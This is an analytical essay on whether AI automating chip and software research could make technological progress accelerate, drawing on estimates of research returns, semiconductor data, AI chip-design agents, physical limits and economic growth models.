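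The data also cover only one kind of extra thinking, since the industry added more people with ordinary brains between 1971 and 2014. Hanson modeled a future economy of "ems", software copies of human brains, in which more computing power means more workers with human minds. Yudkowsky thought that faster, larger and better-designed minds would matter far more than additional ones, partly because adding workers can't always speed up a task. The data therefore provide evidence about Hanson's ems but almost none about the kind of mind Yudkowsky described. Hanson told Yudkowsky that leaving such minds out of a formal model didn't mean he thought their effect was negligible.

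### Research that the count may have missed

The estimate of r is not very sensitive to errors in counting researchers, because it depends on doublings. For r to fall to 1, effort would have had to rise a million-fold instead of 18-fold.

Equipment makers matter here because, by Pillai's estimates, they drove most of the acceleration in processor performance in the 1990s. Bloom and colleagues count many of them, but if the research they missed equaled a tenth of the counted effort in 1971 and half in 2014, total effort would have risen about 25-fold, and r would be 4.3. Counting only Intel would cause the opposite error, making r too low. Intel was founded in 1968, so its research grew from almost nothing, partly by taking over a larger share of the industry's work, and therefore grew faster than research across the industry.

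The 18-fold figure also compares one year's effort with another's, whereas *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) defines r by cumulative effort, since today's technology builds on all the research done so far. The two measures give the same r if effort has always grown at the same rate, but chip research was still new in 1971. If it had started in 1959 and grown by 7% a year, cumulative effort would have risen about 32-fold between 1971 and 2014, or five doublings, and r would be 4.

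Chipmakers also use ideas from physics, chemistry and optics that they did not fund. Sobkowicz cites estimates that scientific publications have grown by about 5% a year since 1945 and that the number of researchers has risen roughly in step. If half of the progress in chips came from this outside research, combined effort would have grown by 6% a year, and its r would be 5.8. But if AI took over only the industry's half, only half of that figure, 2.9, would count towards the feedback. That is well below 5 but still comfortably above 1.

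### Machines and experiments counted as researchers

Dividing research budgets by a wage counts spending on lithography machines and test wafers as if it paid for engineers. AI systems might replace the engineers and still have to wait for test wafers. Davidson and colleagues allow for this by assuming that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research. If AI multiplies only that part, the effective r falls from 5 to 3.

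More generally, if AI can supply a share s of the inputs and the rest stay fixed, growth accelerates only if s × r exceeds 1. With r at 5, AI would have to supply more than a fifth of the inputs, and with r at 1.5, more than two-thirds. This assumes that more of one input can partly make up for a shortage of another. If every new process needed a fixed number of test wafers, extra thinking would soon achieve nothing, however high r had been in the past.

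Better computers also helped the human researchers, and the wage method leaves out most of that help. It includes what companies spend on computers but doesn't adjust for the computing power a dollar buys, which doubles every two years. Some progress that looks like a high return on research may therefore have come from better computers.

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) offers a way to estimate how much computing contributes to research output. It treats computing as capital that researchers use, and infers its weight from how US research organisations divide their income. About 80% goes to employees and 20% to capital, so in the paper's formula output is proportional to K^0.2 × L^0.8, where K is computing and L is the number of researchers. Doubling computing with the same number of researchers raises output by only 15%. This fits the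 slow growth of AI papers and patents, which doubled about every ten years while computing doubled every two. The formula fits AI test scores less well, since the paper's index of those scores doubled every two and a half to three years.

Their figures are for AI research, but the same weights give a rough correction for chips. If computing grew by 35% a year and the workforce by 7%, effective research effort grew by 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 7 = 12.6% a year, and r falls from 5 to 2.8.

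This would explain why better chips have helped engineers design chips for half a century without causing runaway progress. With a weight of 0.2, computing contributes 0.2 × 2.8 = 0.56 to the feedback. This is less than 1, so the feedback was too weak to accelerate progress without ever more people. If AI could replace the researchers as well as assist them, the feedback would be the full 2.8. If it could replace only their thinking, which makes up 60% of the inputs, the figure would be about 1.7, or somewhat more because the tools would keep improving. The sceptics' observation about the past and Shulman's claim about the future can therefore both be true, but the margin above 1 is smaller than an r of 5 suggests.

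Thorstad also objects to treating computing as labour because intelligence does not grow in proportion to computing. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks, exponential growth in computing has brought roughly linear gains on the usual scales. Shulman's argument mostly avoids this problem. Once an AI system can do an engineer's job, twice as much computing can run two copies, without either being more intelligent. The objection does count against the next adjustment by Davidson and colleagues, who raise r from 3 to about 6 because more computing can also train more capable systems.

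### The choice of output matters more

Bloom and colleagues measured chip density, while Shulman spoke of computing per dollar. The difference hardly mattered between 1971 and 2014, because both doubled 20 times or slightly more. Since then the measures of chip progress have diverged widely, so r depends on which one is used.

On Flamm's figures, the cost per transistor halved about every three years until the mid-1990s and every two years after that, or 16 to 17 times in total between 1971 and 2012. Research effort doubled four times over those years, so r was about 4.1. Or-Bach and Google's Milind Shah have argued that the cost has not fallen since 28 nm. If it stayed flat from 2012 to 2025 while effort kept growing by 7% a year, r is zero for those years but still about 3.1 for the whole period since 1971. An average over half a century can therefore stay well above 1 more than a decade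 after returns have vanished.

The next table applies the same method to other measures of recent progress. Bloom and colleagues' data end in 2014, so the table shows r assuming that research effort then either kept growing by 7% a year or grew at twice that rate.

| Measure of output | Period | Yearly change | r if effort grew 7% a year | r if effort grew 14% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic density, 28 nm to 7 nm | 2011–2018 | +29% | 3.8 | 1.9 |
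| Logic density, 7 nm to 2 nm | 2018–2025 | +16% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Price per logic transistor, 28 nm to 7 nm | 2011–2018 | −8% | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Price per logic transistor, 7 nm to 2 nm | 2018–2025 | about flat | 0 | 0 |
| Desktop processors, performance per dollar | 2009–2019 | +11.5% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Nvidia AI chips, 8-bit performance per dollar | 2016–2025 | +41% | 5.1 | 2.6 |

The estimates range from zero to 5, a far wider spread than errors in counting researchers could plausibly produce. They are also rough, because technology responds slowly to changes in the pace of research, so the ratio of growth rates can mislead over a short period. In the hiring freeze example, progress continued for decades with no growth in effort.

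Performance per dollar is the right kind of measure for a feedback loop in which AI does the research, because the AI would run on whole chips, not single transistors. That favours the row for AI chips, but the figure in that row is probably too high. Companies have invested heavily in AI chips, so research on them has very likely grown by more than 7% a year. Much of the improvement also came from narrower number formats and specialised instructions, gains that chip designers can't repeat many times. The narrower formats were useful only because machine-learning researchers found ways to make models work with them, and a count of chip engineers leaves those researchers out.

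Transistor prices are a poor measure of this feedback, but they will matter more if the gains from design run out, because performance per dollar will then depend more on density and wafer costs, where recent returns look much lower. The price rows also include the foundry's profit, so part of the flat price may reflect TSMC's market power instead of poor returns on research.

Shulman accepts that r has fallen, as do Davidson and colleagues. Shulman told Patel that it was "a bit lower now", though by less than one might think, because the growth of research inputs had slowed too. If effort grew by only 3.5% a year, the values in the 7% column would double. Davidson and colleagues lower their estimate from 6 to about 4 because easy ideas are found first, then lower it again by an unspecified amount because experts think the current way of making chips is near its limits. They still expect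 r to be "comfortably above 1" and see a roughly 65% chance that AI-driven chip research would accelerate, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

That seems fair on the long record but somewhat generous on the evidence since 2018, unless one relies on the AI chips. The first estimate of 5 is secure for the years to 2014, but every later step rests on judgement, including the doubling of r for more capable AI. Settling the matter would require a count of research effort after 2014 that separates chip design from manufacturing.

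Whatever r is now, it can't stay above 1 forever. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson and colleagues estimate that better chip technology could multiply computing by about a million before it meets effective physical limits. That is another 20 doublings, about as many as the industry achieved between 1971 and 2014. They expect any acceleration to eventually slow, following an S-curve.

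### Adding software to the feedback

A low r for chips would not rule out acceleration, because AI systems could also improve their own software. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI took over AI research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software further. But as with chips, the easiest improvements are found first, so later ones are harder to find.

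Eth and Davidson compare how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. Between 2012 and 2017, for example, the computing needed to run an image-recognition system of a given quality fell 18-fold, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which means r is above 1. The margin is much thinner than in the historical data for chips. Davidson and colleagues quote estimates from Epoch AI of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard kind of optimisation problem), 1.4 for training image-recognition systems and 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems. They put the chance of acceleration from software alone at about 50%.

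With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers might have more ideas than they can test, and training each new system could take months. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have let experiments and training need less compute in the past, so these delays might shrink as the software improves. How far they would shrink is uncertain, and r may be only slightly above 1, in which case even a modest bottleneck could keep progress from accelerating.

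When both kinds of research proceed together, their r values add, because the number of AI researchers that can be run on a given budget depends on computing per dollar multiplied by software efficiency. If a doubling of effort brings 0.8 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of computing per dollar, the workforce doubles 1.3 times and growth accelerates, though neither kind of research would have been enough alone. Davidson and colleagues raise the probability to about 75% for the combination.

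Even a chip industry with poor returns on research could therefore make up the shortfall if software alone fell just below the threshold. But hardware improvements take effect more slowly than software improvements, because developers can run a better algorithm on the chips they already own, whereas a better chip design has no effect until a factory has made the chips.

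## 2025 to 2026: can AI speed up chipmaking itself?

How long that wait lasts depends on what the AI systems are improving. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems take over research at AI companies and find better algorithms. In the chip technology loop, they take over research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes EUV lithography machines, so the same factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots also mine the materials and build and run the factories, which increases the number of chips made.

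| Loop | Main delay | Room before physical limits | Chance that it accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 10¹²-fold | 50% |
| Chip technology | Months to bring new technology into factories, then many months to print enough chips | A millionfold | 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth | 80% |

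They call these numbers very rough. The chances don't account for regulation or other human obstacles, and they measure the room in computing power adjusted for better software.

The production loop is the most likely to have r above 1 because it needs no new ideas. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which puts r at about 1, and any improvement in the robots raises it further. But it is the slowest loop and probably the last to start, because it needs advanced robots. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first. Chip research is harder to automate because specialists outside the AI companies pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice, and many of the experiments are physical.

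### From a design to a working chip

The delay in the chip technology loop is really several delays, and faster thinking shortens some of them much more than others.

According to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), bringing a new leading-edge chip to market takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months and costs well over $400 million. The engineers describe the logic in a programming language for hardware, test it in simulation, and use software to place the circuits and route the wires between them. Testing for bugs often takes more than half of the budget. Nearly all of this work happens on computers, so faster thinking could shorten most of it. Simulations of a large chip run slowly regardless of the designer's skill, though more computers help.

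The factory then needs a set of masks, which costs over $30 million at 2 nm. Software companies can fix a bug with a patch, but a chip company may have to buy new masks and restart production. Faster thinking does little to speed up the machines that make the masks, but it could save far more time by catching the mistakes that force a company to order a second set. Davidson and colleagues estimate that factories can begin printing a new design within weeks.

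A wafer then goes through thousands of steps, which can take months. An engineer who develops AI systems at a Samsung chip factory in the United States says this is one of the delays that AI cannot remove, because the speed depends on machines and chemical reactions. Better scheduling might reduce the time wafers spend waiting between machines.

Suppose design takes 24 months and everything after it takes six. If AI makes design ten times as fast, the total falls from 30 months to 8.4, so new chips arrive 3.6 times as often. Even instant design would only make them arrive five times as often.

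This delay limits how often a new generation can arrive, but not how much better each one is. If AI designers found larger improvements for each generation, growth could keep speeding up for a while even with a fixed delay. Most of the thousandfold gain that Nvidia's Bill Dally described came from design, though faster designers would use up the remaining ideas sooner.

When the first chips of a new design are ready, most of the world's computers still contain older ones. If chip output doubles every year, it takes another year to make as many chips as the industry has made in its whole history. Davidson and colleagues base their "many months" on this calculation. An AI company could get enough chips for its own research sooner by taking a larger share of the output.

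### Why a new process takes longer

A new manufacturing process adds another delay because many of the chips fail at first, and raising the yield at the leading edge has historically taken one to two years. The Samsung engineer, who works on this problem, explains that a change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350, and that some faults appear only when a factory is running a thousand wafers a day. Engineers can't yet simulate these interactions well enough to skip testing on real wafers.

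If a test run takes three months and engineers need another month to analyse the results, making the analysis ten times faster cuts each round from 4 months to 3.1, so engineers learn only 29% faster. AI might save more time by learning more from each wafer, which would reduce the number of rounds needed. Nobody knows how many rounds it could save, and much of the disagreement about r for manufacturing research is about that number.

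To make more wafers, the industry needs more factories, which take two to four years to build. AI could speed up the planning, but concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment has to run for weeks or months to reveal faults that develop over time. The lithography machines are another constraint. The engineer estimates that an EUV machine takes four or five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation, and that customers order 12 to 18 months ahead. ASML's suppliers also have to expand, and grinding a precise mirror takes time even if AI plans the work.

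Davidson and colleagues reply that these delays are not fixed, since AI would also work on shortening them. They cite fruit flies as evidence that very fast production is possible. The flies grow from egg to adult in about a week and can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a population can double roughly daily. This shows that it is physically possible to replicate small brains quickly. But it is very weak evidence about chip factories, as Davidson and colleagues partly concede, because a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software.

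### The Samsung engineer's estimate

The same engineer has estimated how much faster chip production would grow with an AI that could do all digital office work at ten times human speed. Without such an AI, the industry's capacity for advanced chips is forecast to grow by 14% a year. The engineer estimates that with it, capacity would grow 20–30% faster, or about 17–18% a year. The engineer thinks humanoid robots would not change the result much, because machines already do nearly everything in an advanced factory except maintenance and repairs, and people can train as technicians faster than anyone could build millions of robots.

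Capacity doubles in a little over five years at 14% annual growth, and in a little over four at the 17–18% rate with AI. After three years, the factories would have about 8–11% more capacity than without the AI, which is far from explosive growth.

The engineer is moderately confident about the bottlenecks but calls the 20–30% figure "ultimately a guess". The figure covers only the next two to three years, which is less time than many factories take to build, so even a very capable AI could hardly have much effect by then. It also covers only the number of wafers, not improvements in chip design or software. It is therefore evidence that the production loop would start slowly, but it provides almost no evidence about the other two loops or about the production loop after ten years.

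The estimate relies partly on ASML's output, which the engineer gives as about 65 EUV machines a quarter in one place and about 65 a year in another. The quarterly figure is wrong. *Financial performance*, in ASML's 2025 annual report, lists 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025, or about 12 a quarter. The engineer may have used ASML's sales of new lithography machines of all kinds, which ASML (2025) put at 67 and 66 in two successive quarters. The correction slightly strengthens the engineer's case, because the bottleneck is tighter than 65 machines a quarter would suggest.

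The 14% looks more doubtful. It comes from a June 2025 forecast by the industry association SEMI that capacity at 7 nm and below would grow from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028. Equipment orders have risen sharply since then. In July 2026, ASML (2026) gave its yearly capacity for standard EUV machines as about 65, compared with 44 sold in 2025. It planned to add 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring yearly capacity to between 104 and 110.

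By October, ASML expected to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028 and was considering a larger expansion, Nordqvist (2026) reports in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*. ASML forecast sales of €44–45 billion for 2026. Two years earlier, it had given €44 billion as the low end of its forecast range for 2030 sales.

ASML is planning for nearly twice as many standard EUV machines in 2027 as it sold in 2025 because customers ordered more, not because AI made its engineers think faster. Some of what looked like a physical limit was therefore caution about demand. Machine sales can double without doubling wafer capacity, because each year's machines add to a large existing stock. The engineer wrote that growth from 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years would be a reason to reconsider, and ASML's plans reach only about half of that.

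AI chip output can also grow much faster than the number of wafers as long as AI companies can outbid phone and PC makers for them. Once AI chips take up most of the advanced wafers, there is little left to gain by outbidding other buyers.

*The industrial explosion* argues that AI could direct human workers and make them at least as productive as today's best workers, without waiting for robots. In a chip factory, every technician might then repair machines as well as the most experienced one. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* says it is quite plausible that AI systems will quickly surpass human experts once they do all AI research, but questions whether a shortage of very skilled workers is the main constraint on physical technology. In chipmaking, that shortage seems to be only one of several constraints.

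### What AI has done in chip design so far

Design is the step that faster thinking could shorten most, and it also has the best published results. *Design Conductor* describes an AI agent of the same name, built by the company Verkor. In twelve hours, the agent turned a 219-word specification for a simple processor into a finished layout, the file a factory needs to make the masks. It wrote its own tests, compared the processor's behaviour step by step with a software simulator, and tracked down bugs. In one case it noticed that the processor was still executing instructions it should have skipped after a jump, and traced the fault to the circuit meant to cancel them.

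The processor's simulated clock speed was 1.48 GHz, a little below the target of 1.6 GHz, and it performed about as well as a low-end Intel laptop chip from 2011. The layout used a set of 7 nm design rules made for research, and Verkor did not report manufacturing the chip. Students build processors with this basic structure in university courses, so comparing twelve hours with the usual 18 to 36 months would be unfair. Without its memory, this processor covers about 0.003 square millimetres, while a large AI chip covers about 800. The AI models may also have seen similar open-source designs in training, an objection that Verkor's team mentions and rejects.

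That objection applies less to a second paper, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). An improved agent with newer models spent about 80 hours designing a circuit that speeds up language models by compressing the data they keep in memory. Google had announced the compression method only in March 2026, and Verkor's team knew of no existing hardware for it, so the agent is unlikely to have copied a design. The circuit has 5,129 arithmetic units. According to the paper, the new system can handle tasks 80 times as large as the version from about December 2025 could.

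The agent fitted this circuit to run at 125 MHz on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. Using an FPGA avoids the cost and delay of making masks, but the circuit is much slower than a purpose-built chip. Checking a large chip also takes a lot of computing, even when an AI designs it. The agent ran a complete language model through the simulated circuit, but had only enough servers to test 64 tokens of text. The paper suggests that a server farm could test 32,000.

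The clearest comparison with human work is for a small circuit that adds and subtracts numbers. The agent's version ran at 896 MHz on an FPGA, against a target of 800 MHz. Verkor's team reports that this is faster than the equivalent from Xilinx, the FPGA's maker, but uses slightly more logic. All these results come from the company that built the agent. *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025) provides some support from a university, where AI agents working with an engineer designed two simple processors, usually with about a million tokens each. The first was set up to run on an FPGA board.

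AI tools for layout are older. The survey *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025) lists several, including AlphaChip, Google's 2021 system for arranging the blocks of a chip. The blog post *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* mentions that Google's AI shortened the wires on one of its chips by 6.2%, but its author could find little on how much this improved performance. If performance per dollar had risen by the same percentage, the gain would equal about two months of recent progress in AI chips.

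The post also argues that AI can't revolutionise chip design because placing circuits and routing wires are NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best answer. This objection is weak because human engineers can't find the best layout either, and AI only has to find better layouts than they do, or equally good ones sooner. The post makes a stronger point that a better layout is a one-time gain for each design, so it matters less if the underlying technology stops improving.

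There is much less evidence from manufacturing. ASML says it uses AI to bring products to market sooner, plan the order of production and diagnose faults in customers' machines, but its report gives no figures for the time saved. Factories already use AI to look for the causes of defects, but they keep their yields secret. By late 2026, AI could design small chips and parts of larger ones very quickly, but no one had published a measurement of how much it had shortened the development of a leading-edge chip or a new manufacturing process.

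### How much energy an operation needs

If AI did speed up chip research, progress would eventually run into physical limits. One is Landauer's limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit of information. It equals k·T·ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

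Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) turns this into an estimate for AI chips. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one erases at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate results, so one joule could power 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Today's chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement, or about 21 doublings.

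Most of that would need a new technology. Forethought cites an estimate from Epoch AI that the present kind of chip could become about 200 times more energy-efficient, or between seven and eight doublings. If efficiency doubled every two years, those would last about 15 years. The other 14 or so doublings are within Landauer's limit, but they depend on devices that nobody has yet built at scale.

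The limit also applies to operations per joule, while singularity models mostly use operations per dollar. The two can improve at different rates for a while. According to *Semiconductors will see an end of history*, energy makes up only 5–10% of the cost of a data centre. At 10%, computing would still get ten times cheaper if efficiency stopped improving today but everything except energy became free. After that, only cheaper electricity or more efficient chips could lower the price.

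Reversible computing could in theory go below Landauer's limit by keeping enough intermediate results to run each step backwards, so that no information is erased. According to the blog post, this probably wouldn't be worthwhile on Earth, where energy is cheap, because the designs are more complicated and errors are harder to correct.

The production loop has an energy limit of its own. Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could perhaps rise a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now. Multiplying the two gives a 300,000-fold increase, rounded down to 100,000-fold in the table.

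### How small a transistor can get

Silicon transistors approach their limits when the gate is about 10 nm long, according to *Chips in the Flatland* (Trakarnvanich, Sanchali and colleagues, 2026). Engineers can limit the leakage from shorter gates by thinning the channel, but in very thin silicon, electrons keep hitting surface defects and slow down. Gate-all-around transistors only postpone this problem.

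Density can still rise somewhat because the gate is only part of a transistor, and manufacturers can shrink the parts around it or stack one transistor on another. Scotten Jones forecasts that density in 2034 will be about three times the corrected density of TSMC's 2 nm process. That is much less than the 200-fold room for improvement in energy, which suggests that most of the remaining efficiency gains would have to come from something other than packing transistors more tightly.

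Trakarnvanich and colleagues argue for replacing the silicon in the channel with materials such as molybdenum disulfide, which form sheets a few atoms thick. The gate can control the whole sheet, and the surface has no broken chemical bonds to trap electrons, so current flows well even when the channel is less than 1 nm thick. Manufacturers could also deposit some of these materials below 400°C, which is cool enough to add layers of transistors on top of a finished silicon chip and so raise density without shrinking the transistors.

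Researchers built a one-bit processor from such materials in 2017 and have since made more complex ones, but the materials are still far from replacing silicon. Trakarnvanich and colleagues propose that the materials will be ready when transistors made from them, with gates shorter than 10 nm, match the best silicon ones on at least three of five measures. These measures include current, contact resistance and variation between devices. No published result has met this standard. The best short-gate transistors so far are individual demonstrations, while a chip needs billions that behave alike.

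*Semiconductors will see an end of history* is sceptical of the other candidates too. Superconducting circuits are larger than transistors and must be kept very cold. Optical components are 10 to 100 times as large as transistors, but each can carry many signals at once, which makes them the most promising candidate in the post. The author expects chip progress to end in perhaps 30 years, partly because many people have tried and failed to replace silicon.

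A reader objected that this amounts to saying that anything possible would already have been done. The record of failure is real evidence, but it comes from decades when any rival had to catch up with silicon chips that were improving rapidly. If silicon stops improving, a rival that needs twenty years of development will face silicon chips no better than when it began.

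## How much one slowing industry counts against a singularity model

If silicon stops improving before a rival is ready, the case against a singularity will look simple. Sceptics can already make it from the slowdown so far, in four steps:

1. A singularity model predicts that the growth rate of technology will rise.
2. Better chips help engineers design still better ones, so the rise should appear in chips first.
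3. The growth rate of chip technology has fallen.
4. The model has therefore lost support.

Against a few models this argument is close to decisive. Against most of them it is weak, because at least one premise fails.

### Which models predict faster chips

A slowdown in chip progress counts most against Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which implies that the doubling time of computing per dollar is already getting shorter. A forecaster who extends a steady hardware trend until machines match the brain doesn't need a rising growth rate, so a slowdown only postpones the predicted date. Davidson and colleagues expect acceleration only after AI systems take over most of the research, so any pace of chip progress before then is consistent with their model.

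Some forecasts do not depend on any particular technology. According to Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Vinge argued in 1983 that people could be surer of a singularity than of the process that would bring it about. Chip data can't be evidence for or against a forecast like that.

Judging all technology by one industry has misled people before. According to Fisher and Severini, the historian Henry Adams inferred a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from how quickly coal output was doubling, and later predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Coal output soon fell behind that pace, but technology kept advancing through inventions that had little to do with coal. A critic who took the slowdown in coal as a sign of general stagnation would also have been wrong.

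Acceleration is more likely to start in computing than in coal, because AI runs on chips. But software improvements take effect sooner than chip improvements, so the feedback may well appear in software first, and someone watching only the chip industry could miss it.

Growth in chip technology has slowed by some measures but not clearly by others. Growth in logic density dropped from 29% a year before 2018 to 16% afterwards, and the price per logic transistor stopped falling. The performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 41–49% a year since 2016, depending on the number format, with no clear change in trend. Neither rate is rising, so a growth model has to explain a falling rate for transistors and a roughly constant one for computing per dollar.

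### How probable the slowdown would be under each model

An observation counts against a model if it would be less likely with the model true than with the model false. In terms of odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the slowdown if the model is true ÷ chance of the slowdown if it is false)

Suppose someone gives each of four models a 20% chance of being true (odds of 1 to 4) before looking at the chip data. "Slowdown" here means that density growth fell by almost half and AI chips improved no faster than before. Suppose the slowdown had a 60% chance of happening if the model in question is false. All the percentages are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on the model.

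| Model | Chance of the slowdown if the model is true | Ratio to 60% | Chance of the model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware doubling times are already shrinking | 2% | 1/30 | 0.8% |
| Hardware speeds up again when a successor to silicon arrives | 20% | 1/3 | 7.7% |
| World output follows a hyperbola | 45% | 3/4 | 15.8% |
| Growth speeds up only after AI automates research | 55% | 11/12 | 18.6% |

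A slowdown in semiconductor progress removes nearly all support for a model in which hardware doubling times are already shrinking, because under that model only badly wrong data could show a slowdown. It removes almost no support for a model in which progress accelerates only after research is automated. The small loss arises because that model requires research returns above 1, and high returns make a slowdown slightly less likely, unless companies also slowed the growth of their research.

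The 20% in the table represents Kurzweil's usual defence that a successor will take over from silicon, as part of what Fisher and Severini call a "cascade of S-curves". If a successor had a one-in-five chance of arriving in any given year, there would be a 21% chance of waiting seven years or more, but only a 3.5% chance of waiting fifteen or more, so the defence gets weaker the longer the successor takes.

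Counting the same slowdown several times would also exaggerate the evidence. Progress has slowed in logic density, on-chip memory, DRAM density and cost per transistor, partly because very small structures have become hard to make. If these four slowdowns were independent and each cut a model's odds to a third of their previous value, together they would cut the odds to 1/81 of their original value. But if one cause explains all four, the last three add little evidence to the first.

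### World output and the hyperbola

A more direct test of a singularity model uses the quantity it describes. Von Foerster and colleagues fitted their hyperbola to world population, and later population data refuted it. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, as Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*.

Roodman's model uses world output, which he considers a better sign of humanity's capacity to innovate. The growth rate depends on output raised to the power 0.55, plus a constant term and random shocks. Without the constant and the shocks, each doubling of output makes the economy grow 46% faster (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46). The median blow-up year is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

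Roodman's model appears to fit twelve thousand years of economic output very well, but it did worse when he tested it on data it hadn't been fitted to. For each of 14 dates, he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated many possible paths to that date, and checked where actual output ranked among the simulations. If the model were right, these rankings would be spread evenly from lowest to highest. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above 90% of the simulations, and all four results since 1990 were low. The economy grew faster in the nineteenth century than the model predicts, and more slowly and steadily in recent decades.

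A rough calculation shows the size of the recent gap. A hyperbola reaches infinity after 1/(ε × current growth rate) years. With ε at 0.55 and 28 years between 2019 and 2047, the economy should have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. World output actually took from 2000 to 2019 to double, which is 3.7% a year. At that rate, the same formula gives a blow-up in about 2069. (This ignores the random shocks and the constant term.)

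Roodman doesn't know whether the slowdown is permanent or "merely a century-scale pause". One participant in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* argues that periods of slow growth tend to persist, which Roodman's model leaves out for simplicity. The participant argues that including this would delay the expected acceleration by at least 20 to 40 years, and also suggests that population growth may have driven past acceleration. If so, the acceleration won't return as long as people choose to have few children, unless something else, such as AI, can substitute for additional people.

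Slower chip progress is much weaker evidence against this model than slow world growth is. Roodman shows why with a toy economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. In the first generation, investment doubles all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The economy then has four times as much to invest, so each input rises from 2 units to 6. Tripling the inputs raises output ninefold, to 36.

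Growth speeds up because ideas, unlike machines, can be used by everyone at once. Growth can keep accelerating even as ideas get harder to find, because a larger economy can spend more on finding them. Roodman's example is chips, where progress has become expensive but the world has more to invest in it than ever.

When Roodman added natural resources that production uses up, his simulated economy took off, exhausted them and crashed. He therefore reads the infinity as a sign that growth is unstable in both directions. A low growth rate today doesn't rule out a takeoff or a collapse.

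### Nordhaus's seven tests

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs of acceleration in the United States. In his main model, firms produce everything with labour and "information capital", such as computers and software. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms replace labour with information capital as it gets cheaper. If σ is below 1, labour remains essential, information capital earns a shrinking share of income, and growth in output per person dies away. If σ is above 1, information capital takes over and output becomes roughly proportional to it:

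output ≈ c·A·K

If firms invest a fraction s of output in information capital, the amount of that capital, K, grows at the rate s·c·A, where A is its quality and c is a constant. When quality improves by 10% a year, that growth rate also rises by 10% a year, without limit.

The economy can therefore accelerate in this model even if computers improve at a constant rate. If their improvement slowed from 10% a year to 5%, the economy would still accelerate, but later. In a simulation with σ at 1.25, a fixed labour force and computers improving 10% a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years.

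Nordhaus derived six predictions from this model and a seventh from a similar model of consumer spending, then compared them with US data.

| Prediction | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers shift their spending towards goods that get cheaper fast | The shifts lowered consumption growth by about 0.1% a year | Failed |
| Productivity growth rises | It averaged 1.3% a year in 1949–2014, with no upturn | Failed |
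| Capital earns a rising share of income | The share rose by about 0.47 percentage points a year after 2000 | Passed |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | The fall slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Failed |
| Capital grows much faster than output | It grew 0.2% a year more slowly in 2000–2012 | Failed |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Software rose from 0.7% in 1990 to 1.6% in 2012 | Passed |
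| Wages grow ever faster | Growth fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Failed |

Even the two predictions that passed imply that a singularity is far off. Nordhaus defines the singularity as economic growth above 20% a year, which his simulation reaches when capital earns about 80% of income. At the recent pace, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to dominate.

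Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, objected that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. Nordhaus replies that businesses buy 77% of information technology, so any hidden benefit should appear in their measured output. Consumers' purchases of it are about 2.5% of GDP. Nordhaus calculates that underestimating productivity growth in those products by 10% a year would lower measured total productivity growth by 0.025% a year. But a tenth of 2.5% is 0.25%, ten times his figure and almost a fifth of measured growth. An error that size would seriously distort the level of growth, but if it were constant it could not hide an acceleration.

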